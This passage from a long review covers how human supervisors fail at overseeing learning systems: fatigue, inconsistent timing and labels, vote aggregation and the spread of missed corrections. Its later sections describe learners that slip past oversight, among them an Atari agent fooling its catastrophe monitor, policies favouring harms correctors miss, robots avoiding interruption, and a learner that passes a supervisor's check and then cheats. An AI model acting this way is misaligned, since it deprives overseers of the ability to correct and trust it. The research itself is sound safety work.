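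They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether the overseer catches them, which could test their own claim that oversight erodes skill. Suppose a company did this for a year with two groups of programmers, one supervising agents and the other still writing most of its own code. If both groups caught the same share of errors at the end as at the beginning, that would seriously undermine the claim. If only the supervising group got worse, and a week's holiday didn't restore its performance, that would be strong evidence for it.

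At the software company where AI doubled developers' output, careful review became rarer, but developers did not undo more changes. This is only weak evidence in the other direction, because it measures the quality of the code rather than what the reviewers could still do by themselves.

### Annotators and trainers who fade

People who label training data face the same monotony, with no emergencies to interrupt it. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students, all native speakers of Setswana, as they labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five possible labels, two annotators therefore gave a tweet the same label about 94% of the time at first and 68% at the end.

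The researchers looked for signs that annotators were repeating the same label without much thought. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The trend was clear for two annotators and weak for the third.

The increase is suggestive, but the runs are still short. If the final mix of labels came in random order, the average run would be about 1.6 tweets, so a batch with more neutral tweets than usual could produce a similar increase. The annotators also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but their speed was not clearly related to agreement.

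The time between annotators' labels predicted agreement best. When all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, agreement was 0.98, and when they were more than a day apart it was 0.65. The later batches were spread over more days and overlapped with coursework deadlines and tests. Pressure, tiredness and changing standards could all have lowered agreement, and three students are too few to separate their effects.

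Like the increasingly passive supervisors that Ankile and colleagues described, people who train robots tend to give less feedback as training goes on. This may be because the policy has improved and needs fewer corrections, or because the trainer has lost interest, and the log shows the same decline in either case. If the trainer has lost interest and the learning method treats silence as approval, the policy will learn that its remaining mistakes are acceptable. Showing the trainer the same few mistakes early and late in training, and counting how many she corrects each time, would reveal whether the policy or the trainer had changed.

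## When supervisors disagree with each other and with themselves

Even a rested, attentive corrector can judge a situation differently from a colleague, or from how she judged it last week. Two supervisors of the learning car might disagree about when to step in, with one taking control a metre from the edge and the other at half a metre. They might also disagree about how to correct the car, with one steering back to the middle of the lane and the other braking, or about whether driving close to the edge is unacceptable at all.

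Different kinds of disagreement need different treatment. A learning method can allow for uneven timing and clumsy corrections, but more data will not settle how close to the edge a car should drive.

### Stepping in at different moments

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, tested how consistently people choose when to intervene. They collected 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 manipulation tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would have stepped in. Any change in an operator's timing between viewings of the same video therefore came from the operator.

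For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by over 10 frames. At 30 frames per second, that is a third of a second, or about seven of the car's steering commands. The second operator was more erratic, with 39% of interventions differing by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 frames. A hundred frames is 3.3 seconds, about twice as long as the drifting car takes to leave the road.

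The operators could remember earlier viewings, which should have made them more consistent, but they may have taken less care because they had no real robot to protect. Two people are too few to show how much operators vary in general.

Some differences in timing come from experience. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Everyone saw the same recorded run and could intervene once, by placing a point on the map for the robot to drive to. Novices stepped in earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot time to free itself. One participant with moderate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem in that time.

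The novices' early interventions often pointed the robot in an unhelpful direction, and on average it explored no more after their help than it did alone. Novices were still about as confident as experts, rating themselves 7.0 out of 10 against 6.8, while people with intermediate experience rated themselves 4.2. Only five participants were experts, and the statistical analysis treats each person's four runs as independent, so the differences between groups are less certain than the reported significance levels imply.

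People also disagree when they have time to read. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators used one rubric to decide which of an AI agent's 56 actions needed an intervention. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was flagged by all three. On Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the three pairs scored 0.35, 0.09 and −0.18.

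In *DelegationBench* (2026), annotators agreed more often on whether an agent should act than on exactly how it should respond. Three annotators labelled 156 scenarios in which the agent could act, ask first, or respond in one of two other ways. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether the agent should act in 74% to 80% of scenarios, but on the exact response in only 63% to 69%.

Much higher agreement is possible. The two annotators in *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) chose the same label (allow, warn, review or refuse) for 85.5% of 27,819 safety judgements. But they were judging fixed material, while a live supervisor also has to decide when to give a verdict.

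### Why an average hides the problem

Uneven timing by the supervisor is a problem for methods such as RLIF, which penalise the step before a takeover. These methods usually learn a single number for each action, its expected return (the average total reward that follows it). If the supervisor's timing varies, the same action in the same situation will sometimes lead to success and sometimes to a takeover and a penalty, and the average doesn't show how far apart those outcomes are.

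Suppose a robot can push a box gently or hard. The gentle push always earns 6. The hard push earns 10 in six attempts out of ten and 0 in the other four, so it also averages 6. A method that learns only the average can't tell them apart. But in the worst half of the outcomes, the gentle push still averages 6 and the hard push averages only 2.

GAINS learns the whole range of returns an action might lead to. The robot gets 10 points for success and loses 1 for a safety violation or for the step just before a takeover. Two networks each predict 25 values across the range of returns, from low to high. Training discards the highest predictions because such networks tend to overestimate returns. To choose a move, the robot samples several actions and takes the one with the best returns in the lower part of its predicted range.

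The "lower part" is the worst half of the outcomes on two of the simulated tasks and the worst 70% on the other two, so the robot is only mildly pessimistic. When Zhang and colleagues used the worst 10%, the robot learned more slowly. With the worst 90%, it gave too little weight to penalties and also learned less well.

In simulation, GAINS did much better than the other methods on the two hardest tasks, arranging boxes and straightening a rope. It arranged the boxes in 94% of trials, 44% better than RLIF and 67% better than HIL-SERL. On two easier tasks, a method that relied more on copying the corrections did as well as GAINS and learned faster. On real robots, GAINS picked up a spoon and inserted a USB plug with over 90% success after 35 to 60 minutes of training.

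It is less clear that GAINS won because it handles inconsistent people. No experiment tested only the change from choosing actions by the lower part to choosing them by the average. Removing the cautious choice altogether cut success on the box task by 13.4% and added 28 safety violations. Removing a different component cut success by 30.7%, but that component adjusts the training error to suit a large, rare reward and has nothing to do with human timing.

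The simulated tests also used people only to decide when to step in, and trained expert policies then made the corrections. The researchers had used GAINS to train the experts for the box and rope tasks, which may have helped GAINS on those tasks, where its lead was largest. A more direct test would compare the methods under a consistent supervisor and then an erratic one, to see whether GAINS's lead grows.

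### Corrections no better than the robot's own move

Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight supervisors for their method, Q-OIL, and found that they often made poor corrections. The sessions covered three tasks and produced 24 training runs, with about 40,000 steps under human control. The researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its estimates to grade every action.

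A model based on the supervisors' habit of taking over when progress stalled predicted 61% of takeovers in unseen data, compared with 45% for a model based on bad individual actions. But only 17.5% of the moments the first model flagged were real takeovers, so stalled progress explains only part of when people take over.

The share of corrections that were better than the robot's own action ranged from 51.8% to 69.9% across participants. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal than before. People also did worse when correcting than when demonstrating the task from the start. After a corrective action, the goal was on average 3.16 times as many steps away as after the best available action, compared with 1.91 times after a demonstrated action. One likely reason is that a corrector has to start from an awkward position that she would not have got into herself.

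The grades may be somewhat unfair to the participants, because a task can have several good solutions. A robot can grasp an object from the left or the right, and someone who starts from the left may seem to move away from the goal if the reference policy goes right. Averaging this kind of disagreement is also dangerous, because a policy that blends the two grasps may send the gripper straight into the object.

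Q-OIL therefore treats a correction as a hint about where to explore. Each step under human control earns a small bonus on top of the task reward, so the robot tries similar actions more often. If those actions don't lead to success, the task reward will eventually steer the robot towards others. The bonus matters less as interventions become rarer. The method also trains the robot to copy the corrections, but with a low weight.

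A bonus for being corrected could teach the robot to make mistakes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a network called a critic estimates the value of each action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. Suppose jamming the gripper earns no reward, but the person's correction on the next step earns a bonus of 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the critic will add 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the value of jamming the gripper.

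Q-OIL prevents this with two critics:

*task critic = task reward + discount × task critic's value of the next step*

*optimistic critic = task reward + bonus + discount × task critic's value of the next step*

The robot follows the optimistic critic, which counts the bonus for the correction itself. But the value of the next step always comes from the task critic, which leaves bonuses out, so the robot gains nothing by jamming the gripper. In simulation, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with a single critic got worse as the bonus grew.

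On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL's success rate was 10% to 50% higher than that of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. It also improved a large pretrained model controlling two arms. The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 trials, while the best competing method never did. When pouring coffee beans, it succeeded in 7 of 10 trials against 3, but ten trials are too few to show much. One person supervised the training on the three single-arm tasks, so those results don't show how well the method handles different people.

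The choice of simulated corrector also affects how learning methods rank in research. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six methods by how well they did with real people. Simulated correctors that stepped in when progress stalled gave the same ranking, but those that reacted to single bad actions or intervened at random gave different ones. So the method that does best with a simulated corrector may not be the best with a person.

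### Asking again three days later

Time pressure explains some of this inconsistency, but people also contradict themselves when they aren't rushed. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared two chatbot answers to a question they had asked earlier. Ten of them rejudged 75 of the same pairs three days later, without seeing their original choices.

| First judgement | Preferred the same answer again |
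|---|---|
| One answer "much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| One answer "slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

Some of the other 32% answered "about the same" rather than switching sides. Ties made up 18% of answers in the full study, so someone choosing at random would match an earlier preference about 41% of the time. The gap between 73.9% and 58.6% could be chance because there were so few repeats, though it makes sense that strong preferences are more stable.

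These percentages aren't directly comparable with the frame counts in the replay study, because supervisors chose the better answer in one task and decided when to act in the other. Together, the two results suggest that giving supervisors more time would not make them fully consistent.

Some answers may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an annotator who rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They argue that people asked to rate something they have no opinion about will produce a number anyway. They chose such cases because the ratings conflicted, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

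An analysis of *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of judgements about harm, is a better guide to how often people contradict themselves. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. This result is based on only three pairs of requests, rated by about 100 people.

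Inconsistent annotators also rated harm 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency is not random noise. Removing them changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Removing annotators at random would also change some close votes, and an annotator can be consistent without being accurate, for example by rating every request 100.

Asking supervisors the same question more than once separates two causes of disagreement. If a supervisor contradicts herself, her answers are noisy. If two supervisors are each consistent but disagree with each other, they have different standards. The raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), who judged how similar pairs of AI responses were, were closer to the second case. Their ratings were stable when they saw a pair again much later, but they agreed only modestly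 with one another about similarity of meaning (0.33 on a kappa-like scale).

### Two votes or one veto

An obvious remedy for noisy judgements is to ask several people. Suppose three supervisors each catch 80% of dangerous actions and raise a false alarm on 5% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent. The group's error rates depend on how many of them must raise an alarm to stop the system.

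| Rule for stopping | Dangers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor working alone | 80% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| At least two of three | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.01% |

If any of the three supervisors can veto, a danger gets through only when all three miss it, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. A majority vote catches a danger when exactly two supervisors see it (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384) or all three do (0.512), for a total probability of 0.896.

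Majority voting misses fewer dangers and raises fewer false alarms than a single supervisor. The veto misses far fewer dangers than majority voting but interrupts more often. If 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous, a majority will miss about one of them and raise 72 false alarms. The veto will miss about one danger in 125 and raise 1,425 false alarms per 10,000 actions. The veto makes sense if a miss means a crash and a false alarm means a short pause, but less so if every pause blocks a junction or people start to ignore the alarms.

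A majority can also do worse than one person. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, show that a large group gets both kinds of case right only if the share of votes needed lies between the individual false-alarm rate and the individual catch rate:

*false-alarm rate < share of votes needed < catch rate*

In the example, a majority vote works because 50% lies between 5% and 80%. A majority vote fails when most supervisors miss most dangers. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. If three such people judged independently, a majority vote would block only 5% of dangerous commands, while letting any one of them veto a command would block 35%.

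### Shared blind spots, shared effort and slow votes

All these figures assume that supervisors' errors are independent, which is the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose 10% of dangers are invisible to everyone, perhaps because they lie outside the camera's view, and each supervisor still catches 80% overall. Three supervisors who can each veto an action would then catch 89.9% of dangers instead of 99.2%, and even a hundred supervisors could not catch more than 90%. If the camera's view is the problem, adding a second camera would help more than adding a fourth supervisor.

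People may also try less hard when they know someone else is checking, an effect psychologists call *social loafing*. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) cites two aviation studies in which pairs monitoring an autopilot caught no more failures than people working alone. In one study of a simulated chemical plant, each member of a pair checked so much less that the pair together checked no more than one person working alone.

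In Cymek's own experiments, pairs of people searched images for rare targets, one person after the other. The pairs found more targets than a person working alone, whether or not the second inspector could see the first one's marks. The second inspector spent less time searching when the marks were visible, but there was no sign of loafing when they were hidden. Hiding the first verdict therefore seems sensible where one check can follow another. But live supervisors have to watch at the same time, and the evidence of loafing is stronger for that arrangement.

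Voting also takes time. Supervisors of the drifting car have 1.75 seconds to respond. Suppose three of them react like the young drivers in Körber's experiment, whose take-over times averaged 2.58 seconds, and that their times are independent and log-normally distributed.

| Rule for taking over | In time |
|---|---|
| One supervisor working alone | 19% |
| Any one of three | 46% |
| At least two of three | 9% |

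A veto takes effect as soon as the quickest supervisor objects, but a majority needs a second vote, so it is less likely than one person to meet this deadline. Majority voting is therefore a poor rule for emergencies, even if it filters out mistakes well.

The veto becomes the slow rule if nothing can happen without approval, because the system must wait for all three reviewers to approve. In the earlier queue example, a reviewer receiving 100 requests an hour took 3 minutes on average to answer. With three such reviewers, each with an independent queue, the average wait for the last answer is 5.5 minutes. The company also pays for three reviews of every request.

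### Estimating who is reliable

A simple vote gives a careful supervisor and a careless one equal weight. Weighting them by accuracy would be better, but measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answers, and often nobody does. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating accuracy without knowing the right answers, applied to medical records, in which different observers can record different facts about the same patient.

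Their method estimates the right answers and each person's error rates together. Applied to supervisors, it goes like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each action as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each supervisor's verdicts with those answers to estimate how often she catches dangers and how often she raises false alarms.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each action was dangerous, giving more weight to reliable supervisors.
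4. Repeat the second and third steps, using the new probabilities, until the numbers settle.

The third step multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous by a factor for each supervisor's decision. Suppose Ana stops 80% of dangerous actions and 5% of safe ones. Her "stop" multiplies the odds by 80/5, or 16, and her approval multiplies them by 20/95, or about 0.21. Ben and Carl each stop 60% of dangerous actions and 30% of safe ones, so a "stop" from either only doubles the odds, and an approval multiplies them by 40/70, or about 0.57.

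If one action in ten is dangerous, an action that Ben and Carl say to stop and Ana approves has about a 9% chance of being dangerous, slightly less than before anyone voted. An action that only Ana says to stop has about a 37% chance. A majority vote would stop the first action and allow the second.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives conditions under which this can work for yes-or-no answers. Three or more people are enough if each person's answers carry some information and their errors are independent given the true answer. The iterative calculation can still settle on a solution that isn't the best.

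Dawid and Skene's method improves most on majority voting when people make one kind of error more often than the other, as when supervisors miss many dangers but raise few false alarms. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) includes a simulation with three annotators per item. When the annotators' errors did not depend on the right answer, the method recovered 88.7% of the labels and majority voting recovered 85.4%. When the errors did depend on the right answer, the figures were 88.1% and 79.4%.

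The method can't detect a danger that all three supervisors miss. It labels the action safe and counts all three verdicts as correct. It also needs enough dangerous actions to estimate how often each supervisor catches them, and a good policy produces few. Since it works on a batch of past verdicts, its main use in a learning loop is to clean up the training data afterwards.

### When the disagreement is about values

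Dawid and Skene's method assumes that every case has one right answer. That is reasonable when the question is whether a car left the road, but much less so when it is whether a joke is offensive. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) applied the method to two datasets in which large panels judged whether chatbot conversations were safe. Although the panels were often divided, the method assigned a single answer with more than 99% confidence to 92% of the conversations in one dataset and 98% in the other.

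The method did this by treating people in the minority as bad raters. It estimated that they recognised a truly safe conversation only 50% to 61% of the time, which is close to chance. A simple count of the votes reflected the panel's opinion much better. Kohli acknowledges that this comparison assumes the goal is to recover the spread of opinion, and that someone who believes there is a right answer could reject it.

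A small team can't easily tell a difference in values from a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which examines labels for hateful and offensive posts, notes that with three annotators, a two-to-one split could mean one of them misread the post. In Kohli's main experiments, on a different language task, reliably identifying the items that divide opinion took 20 to 50 people per item, and few robots will ever have that many supervisors.

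Choosing a demographically mixed team may not solve this either. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier research in which people's moral values and individual rating habits predicted their safety labels better than broad demographic categories did. A small team can instead ask each supervisor to judge the same cases again. If the supervisor who dissented does so every time, and on similar cases too, the dissent is unlikely to be a mistake.

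Disagreement between supervisors is a problem for a learning loop because the system has to do one thing. A chatbot can sometimes describe both sides of a dispute, but a car has to drive at a single distance from the edge. If one supervisor always allows 30 centimetres and another always insists on 70, averaging their corrections gives 50, a standard neither of them holds. Someone with the authority has to set the distance. After that, the supervisors' remaining disagreements are about whether the car has crossed a known line, and pooling their verdicts can help settle that.

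## How missed and mistaken corrections spread through learning

Even when everyone agrees how close to the edge the car may drive, the corrector will sometimes fail to enforce the limit, and the car will learn from her failure.

### One missed correction

Suppose the car cuts across an empty cycle lane to take a corner faster. The corrector should have blocked the move, but she was looking in the mirror. Suppose also that her decisions train a monitor, as in the Atari experiment.

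1. The car crosses the lane, saves two seconds and earns a little extra reward.
2. The software stores the state and the action with the label "not blocked".
3. Training lowers the monitor's danger score for this action. Because the monitor is a neural network, its scores for similar actions at other corners fall a little too.
4. The policy update makes cutting the corner more likely, because the move brought reward and no penalty.
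5. When the monitor replaces the corrector, the car attempts the move more often and the monitor is less likely to stop it.

One wrong label among thousands will usually have little effect, but the same omission repeated at every corner will.

A false alarm teaches the policy to avoid a harmless action, and can be harder to undo than a missed correction. If the corrector blocks a harmless lane change and the penalty teaches the car to stop changing lanes, she will rarely get another chance to allow one. A missed correction leads to more of the bad action, which gives her more chances to catch it.

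Mistakes by automatic checks can also spread through learning. In their survey of self-improving robots, Luo and colleagues warn that a grasp detector can miss errors it does not sense. Training can then reinforce an error, and the robot carries it out on real hardware. If the robot breaks an object, restoring the old software won't repair it.

### How small errors build up

A policy can also go wrong when every label is correct, because it never copies the expert perfectly. Suppose the car's policy picks a wrong command once in 10,000 steps while it is in situations the expert has shown it. On a 30-second drive of 600 steps, the chance of such a mistake is about 6%. If the mistake takes the car somewhere unfamiliar, every later command may be wrong as well. An average of 300 steps remain after the mistake, so if all of them are wrong, the expected number of bad steps per drive is about 0.06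 × 300 = 18. Doubling the length of the drive roughly doubles both the chance of a first mistake and the number of steps that follow it, so the expected number of bad steps rises to about 72.

Ross and colleagues state this as a limit on how much worse than the expert a copying policy can be. *T* is the number of steps, ε is the policy's error rate in the situations the expert visits, and each step costs at most 1:

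*cost of copying policy ≤ cost of expert + T²ε*

For DAgger, the limit is

*cost of DAgger policy ≤ cost of expert + uTε + a constant*

Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If an expert can always undo the car's mistake within half a second, *u* is about 10 steps. The table leaves out the constant.

| Length of drive | Steps | Limit for plain copying | Limit for DAgger, u = 10 |
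|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 600 | 36 | 0.6 |
| 1 minute | 1,200 | 144 | 1.2 |
| 2 minutes | 2,400 | 576 | 2.4 |

The comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε in its formula is a different error rate, measured across all the situations that the successive learners reached. These situations are more varied and so harder to get right. DAgger also needs a number of training rounds that grows roughly with *uT*.

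The more important condition is that *u* stays small. DAgger's guarantee is weakest for mistakes that nobody can undo, such as a wrong command on an icy bend that puts the car where no expert can save it. After such a mistake, *u* can be as large as the number of steps left, and DAgger's limit then grows with the square of the task length too.

Later work has weakened the contrast between the two methods. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that plain copying can also achieve linear growth. This holds if training penalises the policy according to how little probability it gave the expert's action, the expert always does the same thing in the same state, the learner can represent the expert's policy, and the same policy is used at every time step. Under those conditions, interactive methods cannot do better without further assumptions.

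*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can improve on quadratic growth in general, even if it can query the expert during learning. The two results are compatible because the 2020 proof lets the expert follow a different rule at each time step, so what the learner learns at one step may not help at the next.

Human correctors don't always do the same thing in the same state. Foster and colleagues find that with such experts, copying error in general grows quadratically with task length again, though growth can still be linear if mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense above. Steering is harder still because it is a continuous action. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that copying errors can then grow exponentially with task length, even in a system that is stable by itself.

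There is still a good case for corrections. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) measures labelling effort per state instead of per complete demonstration, and proves that, by this measure, interactive labelling beats copying demonstrations when mistakes are easy to recover from. This measure is arguably fairer, since a person can label a few informative states without driving the whole route, but it leaves out the time they spend watching.

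### An imperfect expert

All these limits compare the policy with the expert, so they don't measure how good the expert is. If she always brakes too late, a perfect copy of her will too. Luo and colleagues, in the paper that introduced RLIF, account for this in DAgger's guarantee. The policy falls short of the best possible behaviour by at most the expert's own shortfall plus a term for copying errors, and better copying shrinks only the second term.

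A noisy expert usually knows the right action but often gives another. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) constructs a task where a learner that has only recordings of such an expert needs twice as many demonstrations for every added step, or about a billion at 30 steps. The paper also gives an interactive algorithm that can learn from noisy answers because it can keep asking. Asking again helps only if the errors differ from one answer to the next, and many human errors are the same each time.

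### Random misses and blind spots

Suppose a learned monitor estimates how likely the corrector is to block each action, and blocks any action with an estimate above 50%. The corrector never blocks safe actions. She misses 20% of the car's drifts towards the edge, at random. She also misses 60% of the times the car passes too close to a cyclist on the car's far side, where her view is poor.

| Danger | Corrector misses | Monitor's estimate with plenty of data | Monitor misses |
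|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting off the road | 20% | 80% | None |
| Passing too close to a cyclist | 60% | 40% | All |

The monitor becomes better than its teacher at catching drifts because most of her labels for them were correct. It becomes worse than her with cyclists, letting through every dangerous pass because she let through 60% of them.

More data helps with random misses but makes blind spots worse. With five examples of a drift, there is about a 6% chance that most of the labels will be wrong. With 25 examples, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,700. For the cyclist, it rises from 68% with five examples to 85% with 25.

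A lower threshold would help here. A monitor that blocked everything above 30% would stop both dangers, but it would also raise more false alarms if the corrector sometimes blocked safe actions. If she missed 95% of the close passes and wrongly blocked 5% of safe actions, however, she would block both 5% of the time, and no threshold could separate them. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment came close to this, approving 86% of the dangerous commands. A monitor trained to give their most common answer would approve nearly everything.

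The calculation assumes that the monitor can distinguish a drift from a close pass and that it averages over similar examples. A large network can instead memorise individual wrong labels, so random misses can still do harm.

Penalties are less sensitive to a majority of wrong labels, because an action the corrector catches 40% of the time is still penalized 40% of the time. Whether that is enough to discourage the action depends on its reward. If passing a cyclist closely saves time worth 0.5 in reward and each intervention subtracts 1, a close pass loses 0.3 on average when the corrector catches 80% of them. It gains 0.1 when she catches only 40%, in which case the policy learns to pass cyclists closely.

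### The Road Runner failure

Something similar happened in the Atari experiment by Saunders and colleagues. In Road Runner, a coyote chases the player's bird, and the researchers counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe. Learning systems were already known to exploit the game by dying at exactly the right moment, so that the bird repeats part of the first level and earns more points than a half-trained player can earn on the second. The learner could therefore earn more points by getting past the monitor.

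At first the monitor blocked the usual version of the trick, and deaths were rare. After 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to that of a learner without oversight. Videos showed the bird running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. That position looks different from the rest of the game, which is probably why the monitor failed to detect the danger.

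The researchers looked for wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the monitor. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and then retrained the monitor.

| Oversight | Deaths per frame | One death every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 200 frames |
| Monitor with uncorrected labels | 0.002 | 500 frames |
| Monitor with corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 frames |

Twenty minutes' work produced a twentyfold improvement, which suggests that a small number of wrong labels had caused much of the problem. It is less clear that they caused this particular failure, because a monitor can also fail in a corner of the screen when it has hardly any examples from there, however good its labels are. An even earlier version of the monitor had failed in other ways.

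The researchers found some wrong labels by looking for frames where the trained monitor disagreed with the human label. This works well for random misses, because the monitor has learned the right answer from the other examples. It can't reveal a blind spot, because the monitor has learned the same error and agrees with the label.

The learner could get past the monitor without understanding it. Saunders and colleagues describe the learner's exploration as a random search for inputs that fool the monitor, and the learner earned points in the game when it found one. A monitor that is right on 99.9% of ordinary play can therefore fail much more often once a policy has trained against it.

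### Avoiding harm or avoiding correction

RLIF ties reward to correction most directly, because its only reward signal is a penalty for actions that lead the human to take over. Luo and colleagues tested how much the method depends on the corrector stepping in at the right times.

The simulated correctors varied in skill. One kind intervened 95% of the time when a separate measure of quality rated its own action clearly better than the robot's, and 5% of the time otherwise. The other kind intervened at random. The table gives scores for a robot hand learning to turn a pen, where 100 is the score of a near-perfect expert.

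| Corrector's own score | RLIF, informative timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| About 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |

A corrector who could barely do the task herself could still teach it fairly well when the timing of her corrections was informative, but most of the benefit disappeared when the timing was random. Timing mattered less on a walking task with an excellent corrector, where RLIF scored 109 with informative timing and 107 with random. When a real person corrected a real robot arm, RLIF learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole, with a 100% success rate.

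Under RLIF, the policy learns to avoid whatever triggers an intervention. Suppose a car can pass a parked van in two ways. It can swing wide over the centre line of an empty road, which is harmless but looks alarming, so the corrector takes over 30% of the time. Or it can squeeze past with 20 centimetres to spare, which is dangerous if a door opens, but she can't see the gap from her seat and takes over only 5% of the time. With a penalty of 1 per takeover, the average penalty is 0.30 for swinging wide and 0.05 for squeezing past, so the car learns to squeeze past.

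A policy can come to favor harmful actions that human correctors miss, even without planning to deceive them. It only needs to try some harmful actions that are harder to notice than others, under a reward that doesn't otherwise reflect the harm. Adding a reward for finishing quickly makes this more likely, because the policy then gains from the hidden harm.

The intervention rate, the usual measure of progress, can't reveal this problem. In the pen task, the rate fell as the policy improved, but it would also have fallen if the policy's mistakes had shifted to where the corrector wasn't looking. Telling these cases apart requires counting harms whether or not she noticed them at the time, for example by inspecting the car for scratches.

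### Learners that ignore interruptions

Interventions can distort learning even when they carry no penalty. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward outside falls to 0.5, ignoring the time it takes to go out, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the designers wanted the boxes brought in and the person was only protecting the robot. In a worse case, the robot might learn to disable the off button.

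They call a learner safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it still ends up acting as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether a learner has this property can depend on one term in its update. The two standard algorithms they compare move an action's estimated value towards slightly different targets:

*Q-learning target = reward + discount × value of the best next action*

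*Sarsa target = reward + discount × value of the next action actually taken*

Suppose the car receives a reward of 1 for its current action and its best next action is worth 10, but the corrector makes it stop, which is worth 2. With a discount of 0.9, Q-learning records 1 + 9 = 10 for the current action, and Sarsa records 1 + 1.8 = 2.8. Sarsa therefore assigns lower values to actions that lead to places where people interrupt the car, while Q-learning's estimate is the same as it would be without the interruption.

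Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. A small change to its update makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. When someone interrupts, the modified update uses an action drawn from the learner's own policy instead of the one the person imposed.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. The world must have a finite number of states, with every state reachable from every other, so there can be no permanent damage. The learner must try every action in every state infinitely often, so interruptions can't always succeed, although their success rate may approach 100% over time. Interruptions must also leave the reward unchanged. RLIF and the Atari scheme both penalize interruptions, and Q-learning would learn to avoid that penalty like any other.

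The 2016 paper leaves open what happens with methods that search directly for a high-reward policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, answered this for one family of such methods, evolution strategies, which try variations of a policy and keep those that earn most. In their test, the learner chooses between a real task and a simulated one, and a flaw in the reward lets it earn an extra point by cheating in either. If it chooses the real task, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would cheat there, the supervisor stops the learner, which loses 3 points. Doing the real task honestly earns 2 points.

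| Learner | What it learned to do | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, modified Sarsa | Choose the real task and try to cheat, so the supervisor stops it every time | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Choose the simulation, where nobody intervenes, and cheat | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Choose the real task, behave well in the simulation and cheat in reality | 3 |

Each learner's final policy was the same across all 100 of its training runs. Evolution strategies maximised the reward by passing the supervisor's check and then cheating. Langlois and Everitt say the lowest-scoring learners are arguably preferable, because their constant attempts to cheat make the flaw in the reward obvious.

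The test has only three states, so it shows what can happen but gives little evidence of how often it would happen in a large system. It does show a trade-off. A learner that ignores interventions has no reason to evade them, but it also learns nothing from them, so someone will have to keep blocking it indefinitely. In another test by the same researchers, the learners that left their off switch alone were also the ones that drank whisky, which made their later moves partly random. They ignored the whisky's effect on their moves for the same reason that they ignored the supervisor.

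### What non-intervention reveals

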